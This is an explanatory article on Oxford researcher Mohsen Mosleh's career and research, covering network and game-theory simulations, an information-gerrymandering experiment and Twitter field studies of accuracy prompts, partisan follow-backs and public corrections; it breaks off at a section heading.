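# Mohsen Mosleh's career: from network science to research on misinformation and AI fact-checking

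## Who is Mohsen Mosleh, and what posts has he held?

Mohsen Mosleh is an Associate Professor in Social Data Science at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department, and a Governing Body Fellow of Wolfson College, Oxford. He studies how people form ties on social media and how misinformation spreads there, including false or misleading content shared by people who believe it. He trained as an engineer and came to the subject through computer models of networks. His current staff profile, *Dr Mohsen Mosleh*, places his work between data science and cognitive psychology and lists him as a research affiliate of the MIT Sloan School of Management.

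### From Sharif to Stevens

Mosleh earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and a Master of Business Administration at Sharif University of Technology in Iran, and worked for five years as a systems engineer in the energy automation industry. Systems engineers design large systems made of many interacting parts, such as a power grid or a group of satellites. His early history comes from INCOSE (2015), a press release by the International Council on Systems Engineering, the discipline's professional body. The release doesn't give dates for the degrees or the job.

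The page on Mohsen Mosleh in Coursalytics, a directory of business courses, reproduces an older MIT Sloan biography with a list of posts and years. It lists him as a systems and software integration lead at Information Technology Architects from 2007 to 2012 and at UIS International from 2008 to 2012. The page is a weak source because it also lists a UIS staff award for 2007, a year before its start date for him there. But the official biographies mostly leave out years, so Coursalytics remains the main source for when each post began, and papers and university notices can be used to check its dates.

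According to that chronology, Mosleh became a research assistant in 2012 at Stevens Institute of Technology, a private university in Hoboken, New Jersey. He completed a PhD in systems engineering there in 2017, with a minor in data science (Coursalytics lists it as "Business Intelligence and Analytics"). His mentor was Babak Heydari, then an assistant professor at Stevens and now an associate professor of engineering at Northeastern University.

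Mosleh's interests shifted toward social questions during his doctorate. In July 2015 INCOSE's foundation gave him its Stevens Doctoral Award, worth $5,000, for research on modelling how the parts of a complex system, which may be people as well as machines, connect. By the time he graduated, he described his research in Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens Ph.D. Graduate Receives Researcher Appointment at Yale* as a study of how the structure of a social network affects how fairly its members treat one another. He said the topic of his postdoctoral work came from a reading group that Heydari ran on computational social science and behavioural economics.

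### Yale, MIT Sloan and Exeter

Mosleh moved to Yale University in 2017 as a postdoctoral associate in the Department of Psychology. The year comes from Coursalytics and is consistent with *Fair Topologies* (Mosleh and Heydari, 2017), which still listed Stevens as both authors' only affiliation that June. Heydari expected him to join two Yale centres for network research, the Institute for Network Science and the Human Nature Lab. Wolfson College's *Mohsen Mosleh*, a short first-person biography, mentions only the psychology department.

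At Yale, Mosleh began working with David Rand, a behavioural scientist who has been his most frequent collaborator since. Their collaboration predates their many joint papers with MIT addresses. In April 2018 they published a simulation of how cooperation evolves, *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018), which lists only Yale addresses, in psychology, economics and management.

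Mosleh then moved to MIT Sloan. Coursalytics places Mosleh there from 2018 to 2020, as a research scientist in its list of posts and as a postdoctoral fellow in its biographical text. No official biography dates the move, so the only check is the affiliations on papers. The April 2018 paper lists only Yale affiliations. *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control* (Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues, June 2020) lists MIT Sloan first and Yale's psychology department second. Mosleh probably moved between those two dates, but authors often keep the address where they did the work, so the move could have been somewhat earlier than either paper suggests.

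The addresses on his papers also place his move to England between June 2020 and February 2021. The June 2020 paper has no Exeter address, while *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter* (Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues, February 2021) lists the University of Exeter Business School first. Coursalytics gives 2020 as the start of his Exeter post, a lectureship in business analytics, roughly equivalent to an assistant professorship. The researchers recruited participants for the Twitter paper in June 2018, under approval from Yale's ethics committee, but Mosleh had left both Yale and MIT by the time it was published.

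Mosleh rose to Senior Lecturer at Exeter sometime before July 2024. He was also a Fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. The older biography lists both the fellowship and the Exeter lectureship as current, and Oxford described the fellowship as a past post in 2024, so it overlapped at least partly with his time at Exeter.

### Oxford and the research awards

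Mosleh's latest post is Associate Professor in Social Data Science at the Oxford Internet Institute, which announced the appointment on 17 July 2024, with a start in October (*Associate Professor in Social Data Science appointed*, 2024). Wolfson College made him a Governing Body Fellow, a member of the body that runs the college. According to the institute, he also supervises doctoral research in its Disinformation Lab.

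The notice names four research awards, without years or amounts:

- the Meta Foundational Integrity & Social Impact Research Award
- the Google Scholar Research Program Award
- the British Academy Award
- the British Science Associate Award

The Meta award appears to be the one in Meta's *Announcing the winners of the 2022 Foundational Integrity Research request for proposals* (2023). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, received 503 proposals and picked eleven. Mosleh was the principal investigator on one of them, a project with Rand and Cameron Martel of MIT on helping users recognise inauthentic accounts. Meta's *2022 Foundational Integrity Research request for proposals* (2022) set the awards at $50,000 or $100,000 each, payable to the researcher's university as an unrestricted gift. Funding from a platform company for research on platforms raises a question of independence, but the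 standard terms gave Meta no control over the research or the publication of its findings.

Coursalytics lists other prizes from Mosleh's doctoral period, including an outstanding paper award from the journal *Systems Engineering* in 2016 and a dissertation award from the Omega Alpha Association in 2018.

### The main co-authors

David Rand combines behavioural experiments with mathematical models to study why people believe and share false news, how political opinion polarises and what makes people cooperate. According to MIT Sloan's *David G. Rand*, he took a doctorate in systems biology at Harvard and taught at Yale before joining MIT Sloan. He is now a professor of marketing and of information science at Cornell University. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *David Rand* describes him as a former MIT professor and a current research affiliate, and MIT Sloan still lists him as a visiting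 professor.

Gordon Pennycook is a psychologist of reasoning and an associate professor at Cornell, where Rand also works. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Gord Pennycook*, he completed his doctorate at the University of Waterloo in Canada in 2016 and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Yale. The 2021 Twitter paper lists him at the University of Regina. In an interview, Mindscape's *Gordon Pennycook on Unthinkingness, Conspiracies, and What to Do About Them* (2025), he argued that people often hold false beliefs more because they do not stop to think than because they bend their reasoning towards what they want to be true.

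Dean Eckles studies how people influence one another through communication technology and works on the statistics of cause and effect needed for this research. He is a professor of management and marketing at MIT Sloan and was a scientist at Facebook before coming to MIT, according to MIT Sloan's *Study demonstrates the value of 'long ties'*.

Mosleh has also worked repeatedly with three other researchers. Cameron Martel, his partner on the Meta project, was still at MIT in January 2025, when Mosleh hosted a talk by him that is listed on the OxTalks page *Dr Mohsen Mosleh*. Antonio Arechar co-authored the Twitter paper, which gives his address as CIDE, an economics research and teaching centre in Aguascalientes, Mexico. Thomas Renault has worked with Mosleh and Rand on how X, formerly Twitter, handles misleading posts. Their research includes a study of fact-checks by X's chatbot Grok, which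 *Asking Grok* (2026) cites.

### Networks, simulations and experiments

A network is a set of people or components, called nodes, and the links between them. A node's degree is its number of links. On Twitter, for example, each account is a node and each follow is a link. Researchers can also define links more loosely. In the 2021 Twitter paper, Mosleh and his co-authors built a network of 1,860 accounts and linked two accounts if the same participants followed both. The more of these followers two accounts shared, the stronger their link, so accounts could be closely linked even if their owners had never been in contact.

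In an agent-based simulation, many simulated individuals follow a few simple rules, and the researcher observes the collective outcome. The agents in *Fair Topologies* play a game in which one player offers a partner a share of a sum of money and the partner accepts or refuses. If the partner refuses, neither gets anything. Each agent has two numbers, the share it offers and the smallest share it accepts. It plays against its neighbours in the network, adds up its winnings and tends to copy neighbours who earned more. The program repeats these steps until the numbers stabilise. Mosleh and Heydari ran it on 26 differently shaped networks to see where the offers ended up. A simulation like this can establish that the shape of a network is enough to change behaviour under the chosen rules, but finding out whether people follow such rules requires data from people.

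Part of that data comes from field experiments, which randomly assign treatments to people in their ordinary setting. Mosleh's use real social media accounts. The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Mohsen Mosleh*, lists one from 2021 with Martel, Eckles and Rand. Twitter users who had posted false political news received a correction from another account, and the researchers looked at what those users shared afterwards. If chance alone decides who gets a treatment and when, a consistent difference in behaviour afterwards is hard to attribute to anything but the treatment.

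A survey experiment also assigns treatments at random, but to participants answering an online questionnaire. Researchers might show half of them a headline with a warning and the other half the same headline without it, then ask everyone whether they would share it. This is cheaper and gives the researcher more control, but Mosleh and colleagues describe drawbacks in their Twitter paper. Participants may give the answers they think the experimenter wants. They also judge a small set of headlines that the experimenter picked, often a mix of true stories and blatant fabrications, while much of what misleads people online is slanted coverage of real events. Many such studies also ask whether a headline is accurate but not whether the participant would share it.

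Their own study took a middle course. In it, 1,901 participants completed a questionnaire and gave their Twitter usernames, so the researchers could compare their answers with their actual posts. Nobody received a treatment, so the study could show that two things were correlated but not that one caused the other.

No one can check every article that thousands of people share, so researchers often use a rating of how trustworthy an outlet is, called a news-quality score, and apply it to every link to that outlet. The Twitter paper used professional fact-checkers' ratings of 60 news sites to grade 11,295 tweets without anyone having to read the linked articles. Links to the BBC, which the fact-checkers trusted highly, raised a user's average, and links to the *Daily Mail*, which they did not trust, lowered it. This method can misjudge individual posts because it lowers a user's average for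 sharing an accurate *Daily Mail* story and raises it for sharing a mistaken BBC one.

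## What did Mosleh study at Stevens and Yale?

At Stevens, Mosleh first studied how engineers should divide a large system into parts and connect them. He then used similar network models to study how fairly people treat one another. At Yale, he studied cooperation and voting, and began testing models on people.

### Dividing a spacecraft into parts

Engineers call a system modular if it consists of separate parts that connect through standard interfaces. In *From Modular to Distributed Open Architectures*, Heydari, Mosleh and Dalili (2016) treated modularity as a scale with five levels.

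| Level | How the system is built | Example |
|---|---|---|
| M0, integral | No distinct parts with functions of their own | Some analogue circuits |
| M1, decomposable | Distinct parts that users cannot easily replace or upgrade | A smartphone's processor |
| M2, modular but monolithic | One physical unit with replaceable parts | A desktop computer's processor |
| M3, static-distributed | Several separate units with fixed roles | Computers that rely on a central server |
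| M4, dynamic-distributed | Several units that pass tasks among themselves as needs change | Cloud computing |

Systems at the higher levels adapt more easily, because their operators can replace or add one part without disturbing the rest. But they also need more interfaces and are harder to coordinate, so the right level depends on how varied and uncertain the demands on the system are. Modularity adds little when a system has one user whose needs never change, and more when it has many different users or a single user whose needs keep changing.

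The researchers' example was System F6, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which also helped fund their work. The programme explored replacing one large satellite with several small ones, called fractions, that communicate wirelessly. This is a move from M2 to M3 on the five-level scale.

In *Distributed or Monolithic?* (2016), Mosleh, Dalili and Heydari simulated the costs of building a satellite as a single unit and as four wirelessly connected fractions. The satellite had a sensor, a processor, a high-speed downlink to Earth and a communications module. If any of these failed or became obsolete, the operator had to replace the whole of a single satellite, but only the affected fraction of a divided one. By the paper's figures, building and launching the single satellite costs about $178 million. The four fractions cost about $274 million, since each needs its own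 body and wireless equipment, but replacing the fraction with the sensor costs about $64 million.

Dividing the satellite therefore paid off only if the project lasted long enough. On average, the four fractions had cost $29 million more than the single satellite after ten years, but $106 million less after 30. A design with two fractions was already $11 million ahead after ten years, though it saved less over 30. In one comparison over 15 years, the four-fraction design had a 55% chance of being the more expensive choice. The simulation left out the cost of integrating the parts and assumed that launch costs rise in proportion to mass. The researchers acknowledged that such simplifications could change the numbers substantially and offered the case as an illustration of their method.

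Designers of a system made of separate units have to decide which units to connect. Fractions of a spacecraft can share more than data over a wireless link. For example, one that is short of power can send its calculations to another with power to spare. But every link costs something to build and maintain. In *Distributed Resource Management in Systems of Systems*, Mosleh, Ludlow and Heydari (2016) approached this choice with a model from economics in which each unit benefits from every other unit it can reach, though less if the connection is indirect, and bears the cost of only its direct links.

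Suppose there are four units, and reaching another is worth 10 directly and 6 through one intermediary. If a link costs each unit it joins less than 4, the best design links every pair, because a direct connection is worth 4 more than an indirect one. If it costs between 4 and 16, the best design is a star, in which one hub links to all the others. Above 16, no links are worthwhile.

These are the best designs for the system as a whole. If the units can drop links themselves, the hub of the star will drop its links once the cost of each exceeds 10, because that is more than the hub gains from it. The system would still benefit from the star at any cost up to 16. The paper applied formulas from earlier work in economics to engineering.

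### Fairness in simulated societies

Mosleh and Heydari studied a similar conflict between self-interest and the common good in *Fair Topologies*, this time with simulated people. These played the ultimatum game, in which one player (the proposer) offers another (the responder) part of a sum of money. Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer offers $4. If the responder's acceptance threshold is $3, the responder takes the $4 and the proposer keeps $6. If the threshold is $5, the responder refuses and both get nothing.

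A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more. Real people usually offer much more. In experiments in 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the sum. Mosleh and Heydari asked whether the shape of a society's network could explain some of the variation between societies.

Each agent began a run with a random offer and acceptance threshold. Agents had an equal chance of being proposer or responder in each game, and an agent's score was its average winnings per neighbour. After each round, each agent compared scores with one neighbour picked at random. If the neighbour's score was higher, the agent copied its offer and threshold with a probability just above one half, which rose slightly with the difference in scores. Small random errors in copying introduced new offers and thresholds. The run ended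 when almost no agent had changed for 100 rounds.

The 26 networks, most of them with 100 agents, included grids, rings, branching trees, random networks and one in which every agent was connected to every other. Because chance differences at the start can affect the outcome, the researchers ran each network from 1,024 starting conditions and averaged the final offers.

Offers ended up higher in networks with strong community structure, meaning groups with many links within them and few between them. Network scientists measure this with a modularity index, a counterpart to the engineers' idea of modularity. Offers were also higher in networks with hubs, a few agents with far more links than the rest, and lower in densely connected networks. They were highest in trees, which have both hubs and strong communities, and lowest in the fully connected network and the random networks.

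Mosleh and Heydari attributed the effect of communities to clustering. Some agents start out fair by chance, and in a close community they can form a cluster from which fair behaviour spreads. In a dense network, agents play so many others that such clusters are unlikely to form. Similarly, hubs help because when a few agents have many of the links, most of the others have only a few neighbours.

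However, the effect of hubs depended on the assumptions. It vanished when the researchers capped starting offers and thresholds at half the sum, reasoning that people seldom offer or demand more. It grew when agents compared their total winnings instead of their average per neighbour. Hubs play more games and so collect more in total, which makes their neighbours more likely to copy them.

A Portuguese team reached a similar result on communities at about the same time. In *Structural power and the evolution of collective fairness in social networks*, Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2017) simulated ultimatum games in which one agent makes an offer to a whole group. Offers were fairer when agents met the same partners in several groups, and networks designed to maximise these repeated meetings split into close communities. Both teams assumed that people copy successful neighbours, so their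 agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

Mosleh and Heydari described the effect of network structure as causal. This applies within their model, where they could change the network and keep the agents' rules the same. For real societies they had only correlations. For example, they compared two ethnic groups in Tanzania. The Sukuma, who cooperate across whole villages and have several chiefs, made offers within their villages that were 42% higher than those of the Pimbwe, who have one chief and cooperate mostly with family and friends. Mosleh and Heydari concluded that the Sukuma had stronger communities and more hubs, but they based this on descriptions of the two societies, without network data. One could just as well describe the Pimbwe's family circles as close communities.

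### Intuition, deliberation and cooperation

According to Stevens Institute of Technology, Mosleh planned to combine models with behavioural experiments at Yale. His 2018 paper with Rand still used only simulations, but it drew on many experiments about whether people cooperate by instinct or after thinking.

Mosleh and Rand used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate by giving up something so that the other gains more. In their simulations, a player who cooperated gave up 1 point and the other player gained 4. If both cooperate, each gains 3 points overall, and if neither does, each gets 0. In a one-shot game, a player always does better by defecting, which means not cooperating. In a repeated game, cooperation can be worthwhile because the partner can return the favour in the next round or withhold it. Agents in the model could either always defect or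 play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move.

Agents in the model could also use either intuition or deliberation. Dual-process theories in psychology describe intuition as quick and easy but inflexible, and deliberation as effortful but able to adapt to the situation. An agent that used intuition behaved the same way in one-shot and repeated games. An agent that deliberated could adjust its choice to the type of game, but deliberating reduced its payoff by a random amount between 0 and 1. Each agent had a threshold, T, for the largest reduction it would accept.

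Adam Bear and Rand had developed this model in 2016 for a population in which anyone could meet anyone. If repeated games are rare in such a population, the successful agents always defect and never deliberate. If repeated games are common enough, the successful agents cooperate by intuition, but defect when they deliberate and find that the game is one-shot. Their threshold is T = c(1 − p), where c is the cost of cooperating and p is the probability that a game is repeated. (The methods section of the 2018 paper reverses the meaning of p, apparently by mistake.)

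The formula reflects the value of deliberation, which saves these agents the cost of cooperating, c, but only if the game is one-shot (probability 1 − p). With c = 1 and p = 0.7, T is 0.3. The cost of deliberating is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, so an agent with this threshold deliberates 30% of the time. Since 30% of games are one-shot, it defects in only 9% of all games.

Mosleh and Rand placed these agents in networks and varied the average number of neighbours. In sparser networks, intuitive cooperation prevailed at lower values of p, and the cooperators deliberated less. On a ring where each agent had only two neighbours, cooperation prevailed at every value of p. Agents with the same strategy tend to cluster in sparse networks, so cooperators often meet other cooperators. Deliberation is also less useful there, because an agent that switches to defection is likely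 to meet a partner that does the same.

The results were almost identical on four types of network with the same average number of neighbours, including one with hubs. Sparseness therefore seems to have mattered much more than any other feature of the network, whereas communities and hubs had made a difference in *Fair Topologies*.

Mosleh and Rand cautioned that their results might depend on the assumption that the payoff an agent gives up to deliberate is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Jagau and van Veelen (2017) had shown in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* that, with other distributions, agents that defect by intuition and deliberate in order to cooperate can also succeed.

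Experiments with people have not settled the matter either. In a meta-analysis, Rand found that intuition tends to favour cooperation. A replication by several laboratories then cast doubt on whether time pressure makes people more cooperative, although 66% of its participants under time pressure missed the deadline for answering. A later experiment, *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, found the opposite of what the intuitive-cooperation theory predicts.

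In 2020 Mosleh and colleagues used a related model to study what happens when people interact on a global scale and affect a shared environment. They found that global contact could either favour or disfavour deliberate thinking.

### Voting with partial information

Mosleh's next project with Rand tested a network model on people. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) studied how groups vote when each member can see the intentions of only some of the others. Alexander Stewart of the University of Houston was the lead author, and Joshua Plotkin of the University of Pennsylvania was also on the team. Mosleh helped design the experiments and analyse the data, but did not develop the mathematical model. He and Antonio Arechar ran the experiments, collecting the data in March 2018 with approval from Yale's ethics committee.

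Each game had 24 players in two parties of 12 and lasted four minutes. Players could change their voting intention at any time while they watched a poll of some of the other players. A party needed more than 60% of the final vote to win, or at least 15 votes, so at least three members of the other party had to vote for it. Members of the winning party received a payoff of 2 and members of the losing party received 0.5. If neither party won, nobody received anything. Players therefore wanted their own party to win, but were better off losing than ending in deadlock.

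In ordinary gerrymandering, a party draws electoral districts so that its opponents waste many of their votes. Information gerrymandering wastes influence instead of votes. Every player appeared in the same number of polls, but the researchers chose which ones. A party does best if it influences as many people as possible just enough to change their votes, without wasting influence on people it has already convinced.

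The experiments had 2,520 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. When each poll showed three players from each party, the vote split almost evenly on average and 55% of games produced a winner. When the network favoured one party, that party's average vote share rose to 57%, even though the parties were the same size. When both parties' members saw mostly their own side, only 15% of games produced a winner.

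The team also tried automated players, or bots, that always voted for their own party. Six bots placed to favour one party raised its average share to 53%, but did not clearly increase its chance of winning. When both parties had such bots, every game ended in deadlock.

These estimates are less precise than you might expect from the number of participants, because each game gives only one result and the study had 120 sessions in all. The 95% confidence interval for the favoured party's share in the main experiment ran from 53% to 60%.

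The researchers looked for similar imbalances in records of which legislators sponsored bills together and in online political networks. They found them in six of eight European parliamentary chambers and in online networks from before three US elections. The imbalance favoured Republicans among blogs in 2004 and on Twitter in 2010, and Democrats in news reading in 2016. These imbalances were about as large as those that had skewed the vote by more than 10% in the model and experiments, but the researchers did not measure the effect on any real election.

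An imbalance in a network does not show that anyone changed their vote because of it. The game's incentives are also closer to those of a legislature than a general election. Legislators who need a large majority to pass a bill may prefer a compromise to deadlock, but ordinary voters rarely gain anything by helping their opponents win by more. In MIT News' *How "information gerrymandering" influences voters*, Rand made the broader claim that network structure "can really fundamentally influence the outcomes of elections". Mosleh, who led the experimental work according to the article, spoke only about the experiments, which he valued because they let the team test the mathematical models' predictions.

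## What did the work with Rand, Pennycook and Eckles at MIT and Exeter find?

At MIT and Exeter, Mosleh moved from simulating societies to studying real Twitter accounts. Between February 2021 and November 2022, he and his co-authors published five studies of what people share on Twitter, whom they follow, and how they react to prompts and corrections.

| Subject and year | Mosleh's co-authors | Method | People studied |
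|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking style and Twitter behaviour, 2021 | Pennycook, Arechar, Rand | Questionnaire linked to Twitter data | 1,901 |
| Accuracy prompts, 2021 | Pennycook, Epstein, Arechar, Eckles, Rand | Survey experiments and a field experiment | 5,379 in the field experiment |
| Political ties, 2021 | Martel, Eckles, Rand | Field experiment | 842 |
| Corrections, 2021 | Martel, Eckles, Rand | Field experiment | 2,000 |
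| False claims by political elites, 2022 | Rand | Analysis of accounts followed | 5,000 |

Rand worked on all five studies, Pennycook on the two about how people think before they share, and Eckles on the three that included field experiments.

### Thinking style and behaviour on Twitter

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures how readily people question the first answer that comes to mind. One question asks what place a runner is in after passing the runner in second. Many people think "first", but the answer is second. Participants in the 2021 Twitter study answered seven such questions, and their score was the proportion they got right.

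Mosleh and colleagues wanted to test two views of what reasoning does in everyday life. Some psychologists argue that people mainly use it to justify what they have already decided by intuition. If so, a person's test score should predict little about their behaviour outside the laboratory. Others argue that people who reflect more make better everyday judgements. In their 2018 model, Mosleh and Rand had compared intuition and deliberation only in simulated agents.

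The results favoured the second view, but the differences were modest. Each additional standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) in a user's test score was associated with 23% higher odds of retweeting a BBC link and 21% lower odds of retweeting a *Daily Mail* link. Across all 60 rated news sites, higher scorers shared links from more trustworthy outlets. This association was less than half as strong as the one between being more politically conservative and sharing links from lower-rated outlets. Both results are based on the 728 users who had shared at least one link to a rated site.

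Higher scorers also followed about 13% fewer accounts for each standard deviation increase in score. They tweeted more about politics and less about giveaways and prize draws, but did not differ significantly in how often they tweeted or how many followers they had. They also used more negative emotional words, although the researchers had expected reflective people to use fewer emotional words.

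The network of 1,860 accounts split into two groups. The smaller, with 651 accounts, included Barack Obama, Stephen Fry and NASA, and both high and low scorers followed it. The larger, with 1,209, included the discount shops Aldi and Poundland and an account advertising free samples, and its followers were mostly low scorers. The researchers called this pattern a "cognitive echo chamber". The larger group's followers were also older, poorer and much more likely to be women. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, test scores still predicted which group an account belonged to, but the researchers warned that the followers' characteristics were too closely correlated to separate reliably. Shopping habits may explain the grouping as much as thinking style does.

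The participants were volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and 43% lived in the UK, so they may not resemble Twitter users in general. By contrast, Osmundsen and colleagues found no relationship between cognitive reflection and sharing fake news on Twitter, as Pennycook and Rand (2022) acknowledged in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*.

### Why people share news they could recognise as false

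In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (*Nature*, 2021), Pennycook, Ziv Epstein, Mosleh, Arechar, Eckles and Rand argued for the inattention account, in which people share false news because they don't stop to think about whether it is true, rather than because they don't care or can't tell. Most of their participants considered it important to share only accurate news. Participants also rated true headlines as much more accurate than false ones, but whether a headline was true made little difference to what they said they would share.

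The team expressed the account as a formula for how much a person expects to gain from sharing a post, *x*:

U(x) = −a₁β_F F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + a_kβ_kC_k(x)

F(x) is how false the post is, and each C(x) is another feature, such as how funny the post is or how well it suits the person's politics. Each β is how much the person cares about that feature. Each *a* is 1 if the person is thinking about the feature at that moment and 0 if not, and people can think about only a few features at once. The higher U(x) is, the more likely the person is to share the post.

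Suppose someone who gives accuracy a weight of 2 and politics a weight of 1 sees a false post that flatters their party. If they think about both, the post's value to them is −2 + 1 = −1, and they will probably not share it. If they think only about politics, its value is +1, and they probably will. An accuracy prompt should therefore work by making them more likely to think about accuracy (a₁ = 1), without changing what they care about.

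In the survey experiments, the prompt was a request to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline before the main task. In one experiment, participants who saw no prompt said they would share about 33% of true headlines and 28% of false ones, compared with 34% and 22% among those who saw it. Asking people how funny a headline was did not have this effect, so the subject of the question seems to matter.

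The field experiment tested the same prompt on Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites known for misleading content. The researchers followed these users from automated accounts with harmless themes, such as cooking. Users who followed back could receive private messages, and the researchers sent 5,379 of them one message each, asking whether an unrelated headline was accurate.

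Every participant got the message on a randomly chosen date, so on any given day the researchers could compare users who had just received it with users who were still waiting. Few people replied, and the researchers couldn't tell who had read the message, so the analysis included everyone who was sent one. In the 24 hours after the message, users shared news from more trustworthy outlets.

The increase was small, at 4.8% according to 1Cademy's *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, a set of reader's notes and so a weak source. The notes also mention a 2.8-fold increase in "accuracy level", which probably refers to the gap between sharing from good and bad outlets. If that gap was small to begin with, a slight change in behaviour could nearly triple it.

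The experiment did not have enough data to test whether the effect lasted beyond a day. Pennycook and Rand saw little reason to expect that it would, because attention shifts easily. They recommended that platforms redesign their services to keep drawing users' attention to accuracy, and vary the prompts so users do not learn to ignore them.

### The dispute over accuracy prompts

The main challenge was to a related experiment that did not involve Mosleh. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), Pennycook, Rand and three colleagues gave people the same one-headline prompt and then showed them 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. The prompt nearly tripled their discernment, the difference between their willingness to share true headlines and false ones.

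*How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated the experiment for a programme that checks published findings. The first 701 participants showed no effect, so the programme's rules required more data. With 882 more participants, an effect appeared, about half the size of the original. Discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, compared with 2.8 times in the original study.

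Participants who saw the prompt did equally well in both studies. The effect was smaller in the second because participants who had not seen a prompt were better at distinguishing true headlines from false ones than in the first. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggested people may have become more alert to COVID-19 misinformation as the pandemic went on. The researchers had also replaced some outdated headlines and recruited from a different company's panel.

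Their result is weak evidence of an effect. The main statistical test did not correct for their having looked at the data twice, and in a second test the data were only 1.7 times as likely with an effect as without one. In the original study, the prompt made people more willing to share true headlines, but in the replication it made them less willing to share false ones, as the original researchers had predicted before collecting their data.

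Pennycook and Rand replied by pooling all 20 prompt experiments that their group had run in the United States between 2017 and 2020, many of them unpublished, with 26,863 participants in total. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022), they reported that prompts increased discernment by 72%. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines fell by about a tenth, from 0.341 to 0.309, while willingness to share true ones hardly changed, from 0.396 to 0.404. The percentage is again large because the starting gap between true and false headlines was small, about 0.05.

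The pooled analysis is strong evidence that prompts change survey answers, mainly by reducing people's willingness to share false news. The researchers included every experiment, so they could not pick only the successes, and they analysed them all in the same way. The effect did not fade significantly during a survey. But it was larger on Amazon Mechanical Turk than in more representative samples, and one research group ran all the experiments. The experiments also measured what people said they would share, so they cannot show how well prompts work on a real platform.

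Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, later objected to the wording of the questions. Pennycook and colleagues had asked participants to judge a "claim" to the best of their knowledge, but to say whether they would "consider" sharing a "story". Bell and Buchner suspected that this difference alone might explain why people seemed to care less about truth when sharing. They tested both wordings with both types of question in three experiments, with 451, 595 and 610 participants in Germany and Britain.

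The wording made no difference to accuracy judgements, but people distinguished better between true and false statements when the sharing question asked them to answer to the best of their knowledge. Bell and Buchner concluded that this supports the inattention account, since the wording itself reminds people to consider accuracy. Their result also means that the gap between what people believe and what they say they would share depends partly on how researchers ask. The original surveys are therefore a poor guide to exactly how inattentive people are on Twitter.

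### Following people from the same party

Americans tend to have friends who vote as they do, but those friends often share their interests and live nearby too. To find out whether party itself matters, Mosleh, Martel, Eckles and Rand ran a field experiment, reported in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (*PNAS*, 2021). They created automated accounts that appeared to belong to people who favoured the Democrats or the Republicans, some more strongly than others. Each of 842 Twitter users was then followed by one of these accounts, chosen at random.

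Users were roughly three times as likely to follow an account back if it favoured their own party. Democrats and Republicans showed this preference equally, and it did not depend on how strongly the account expressed its politics. Because the researchers randomly assigned which account followed each user, differences in interests or location cannot explain the result.

Following a stranger back takes one click, so the experiment provides little evidence about closer relationships. It also had no politically neutral accounts for comparison, so it couldn't show whether users were favoring their own side, avoiding the other, or both. Later field experiments by Ajzenman and colleagues and by Martel and colleagues suggest that avoidance plays a part, because users were also more likely to block accounts from the opposing party.

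Mosleh, Martel and Rand returned to the reasons for the preference in *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2025).

In Technology Networks' *How Partisan Politics Leads to Echo Chambers on Social Media*, Rand said that algorithms suggesting new friends would have to actively counter this preference to bring the two sides together. He added that it was unclear whether friendships across party lines reduce polarisation. Mosleh suggested studying the people who form such ties and using the same method to look for bias by race, gender or age.

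Mosleh has since helped check whether published results, including some of his own, can be reproduced from the original data. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents the data and code from 54 papers, including the accuracy-prompt study, the follow-back experiment and Pennycook and Rand's pooled analysis. Claude Code correctly answered 93.4% of 221 questions about the 54 papers' results, and Codex correctly answered 62.1%.

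The scores cover all the papers together, but each paper also had to pass a check to be included. The researchers first ran the code themselves and kept a paper only if its code produced at least two of the published tables or figures. All three papers passed. This shows that the authors' data and code produce those results, but not that new participants would behave the same way. Only repeating an experiment, as Roozenbeek and colleagues did, can test that.

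### When a correction makes things worse

The accuracy-prompt study raised the possibility that correcting people also reminds them to think about accuracy. Mosleh, Martel, Eckles and Rand tested this in a field experiment, *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, presented at CHI 2021, a conference on how people use computers. Automated accounts that looked like ordinary users posted fact-check links in reply to false political posts by 2,000 people.

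The corrections had the opposite effect to a prompt. Over the next day, corrected users retweeted outlets that were roughly 1% less trustworthy. Their retweets also became more partisan, and the language in them about 3% more toxic. The posts they wrote themselves did not change significantly.

Pennycook and Rand pointed out that this is the reverse of what happened when users received a private question about an unrelated headline. The correction, by contrast, was public and critical, and it concerned something the user had chosen to share. Mosleh and his co-authors suggested that being corrected in public shifts attention from accuracy to social concerns such as embarrassment. The experiment could not test this directly because it recorded only what users shared.

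Fact-checks could still be useful despite this result. The researchers measured what corrected users shared next, but a correction could also change those users' minds about the original claim or inform other people who read it. Later research, including *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, has examined what makes people reply to corrections.

### False claims by political elites

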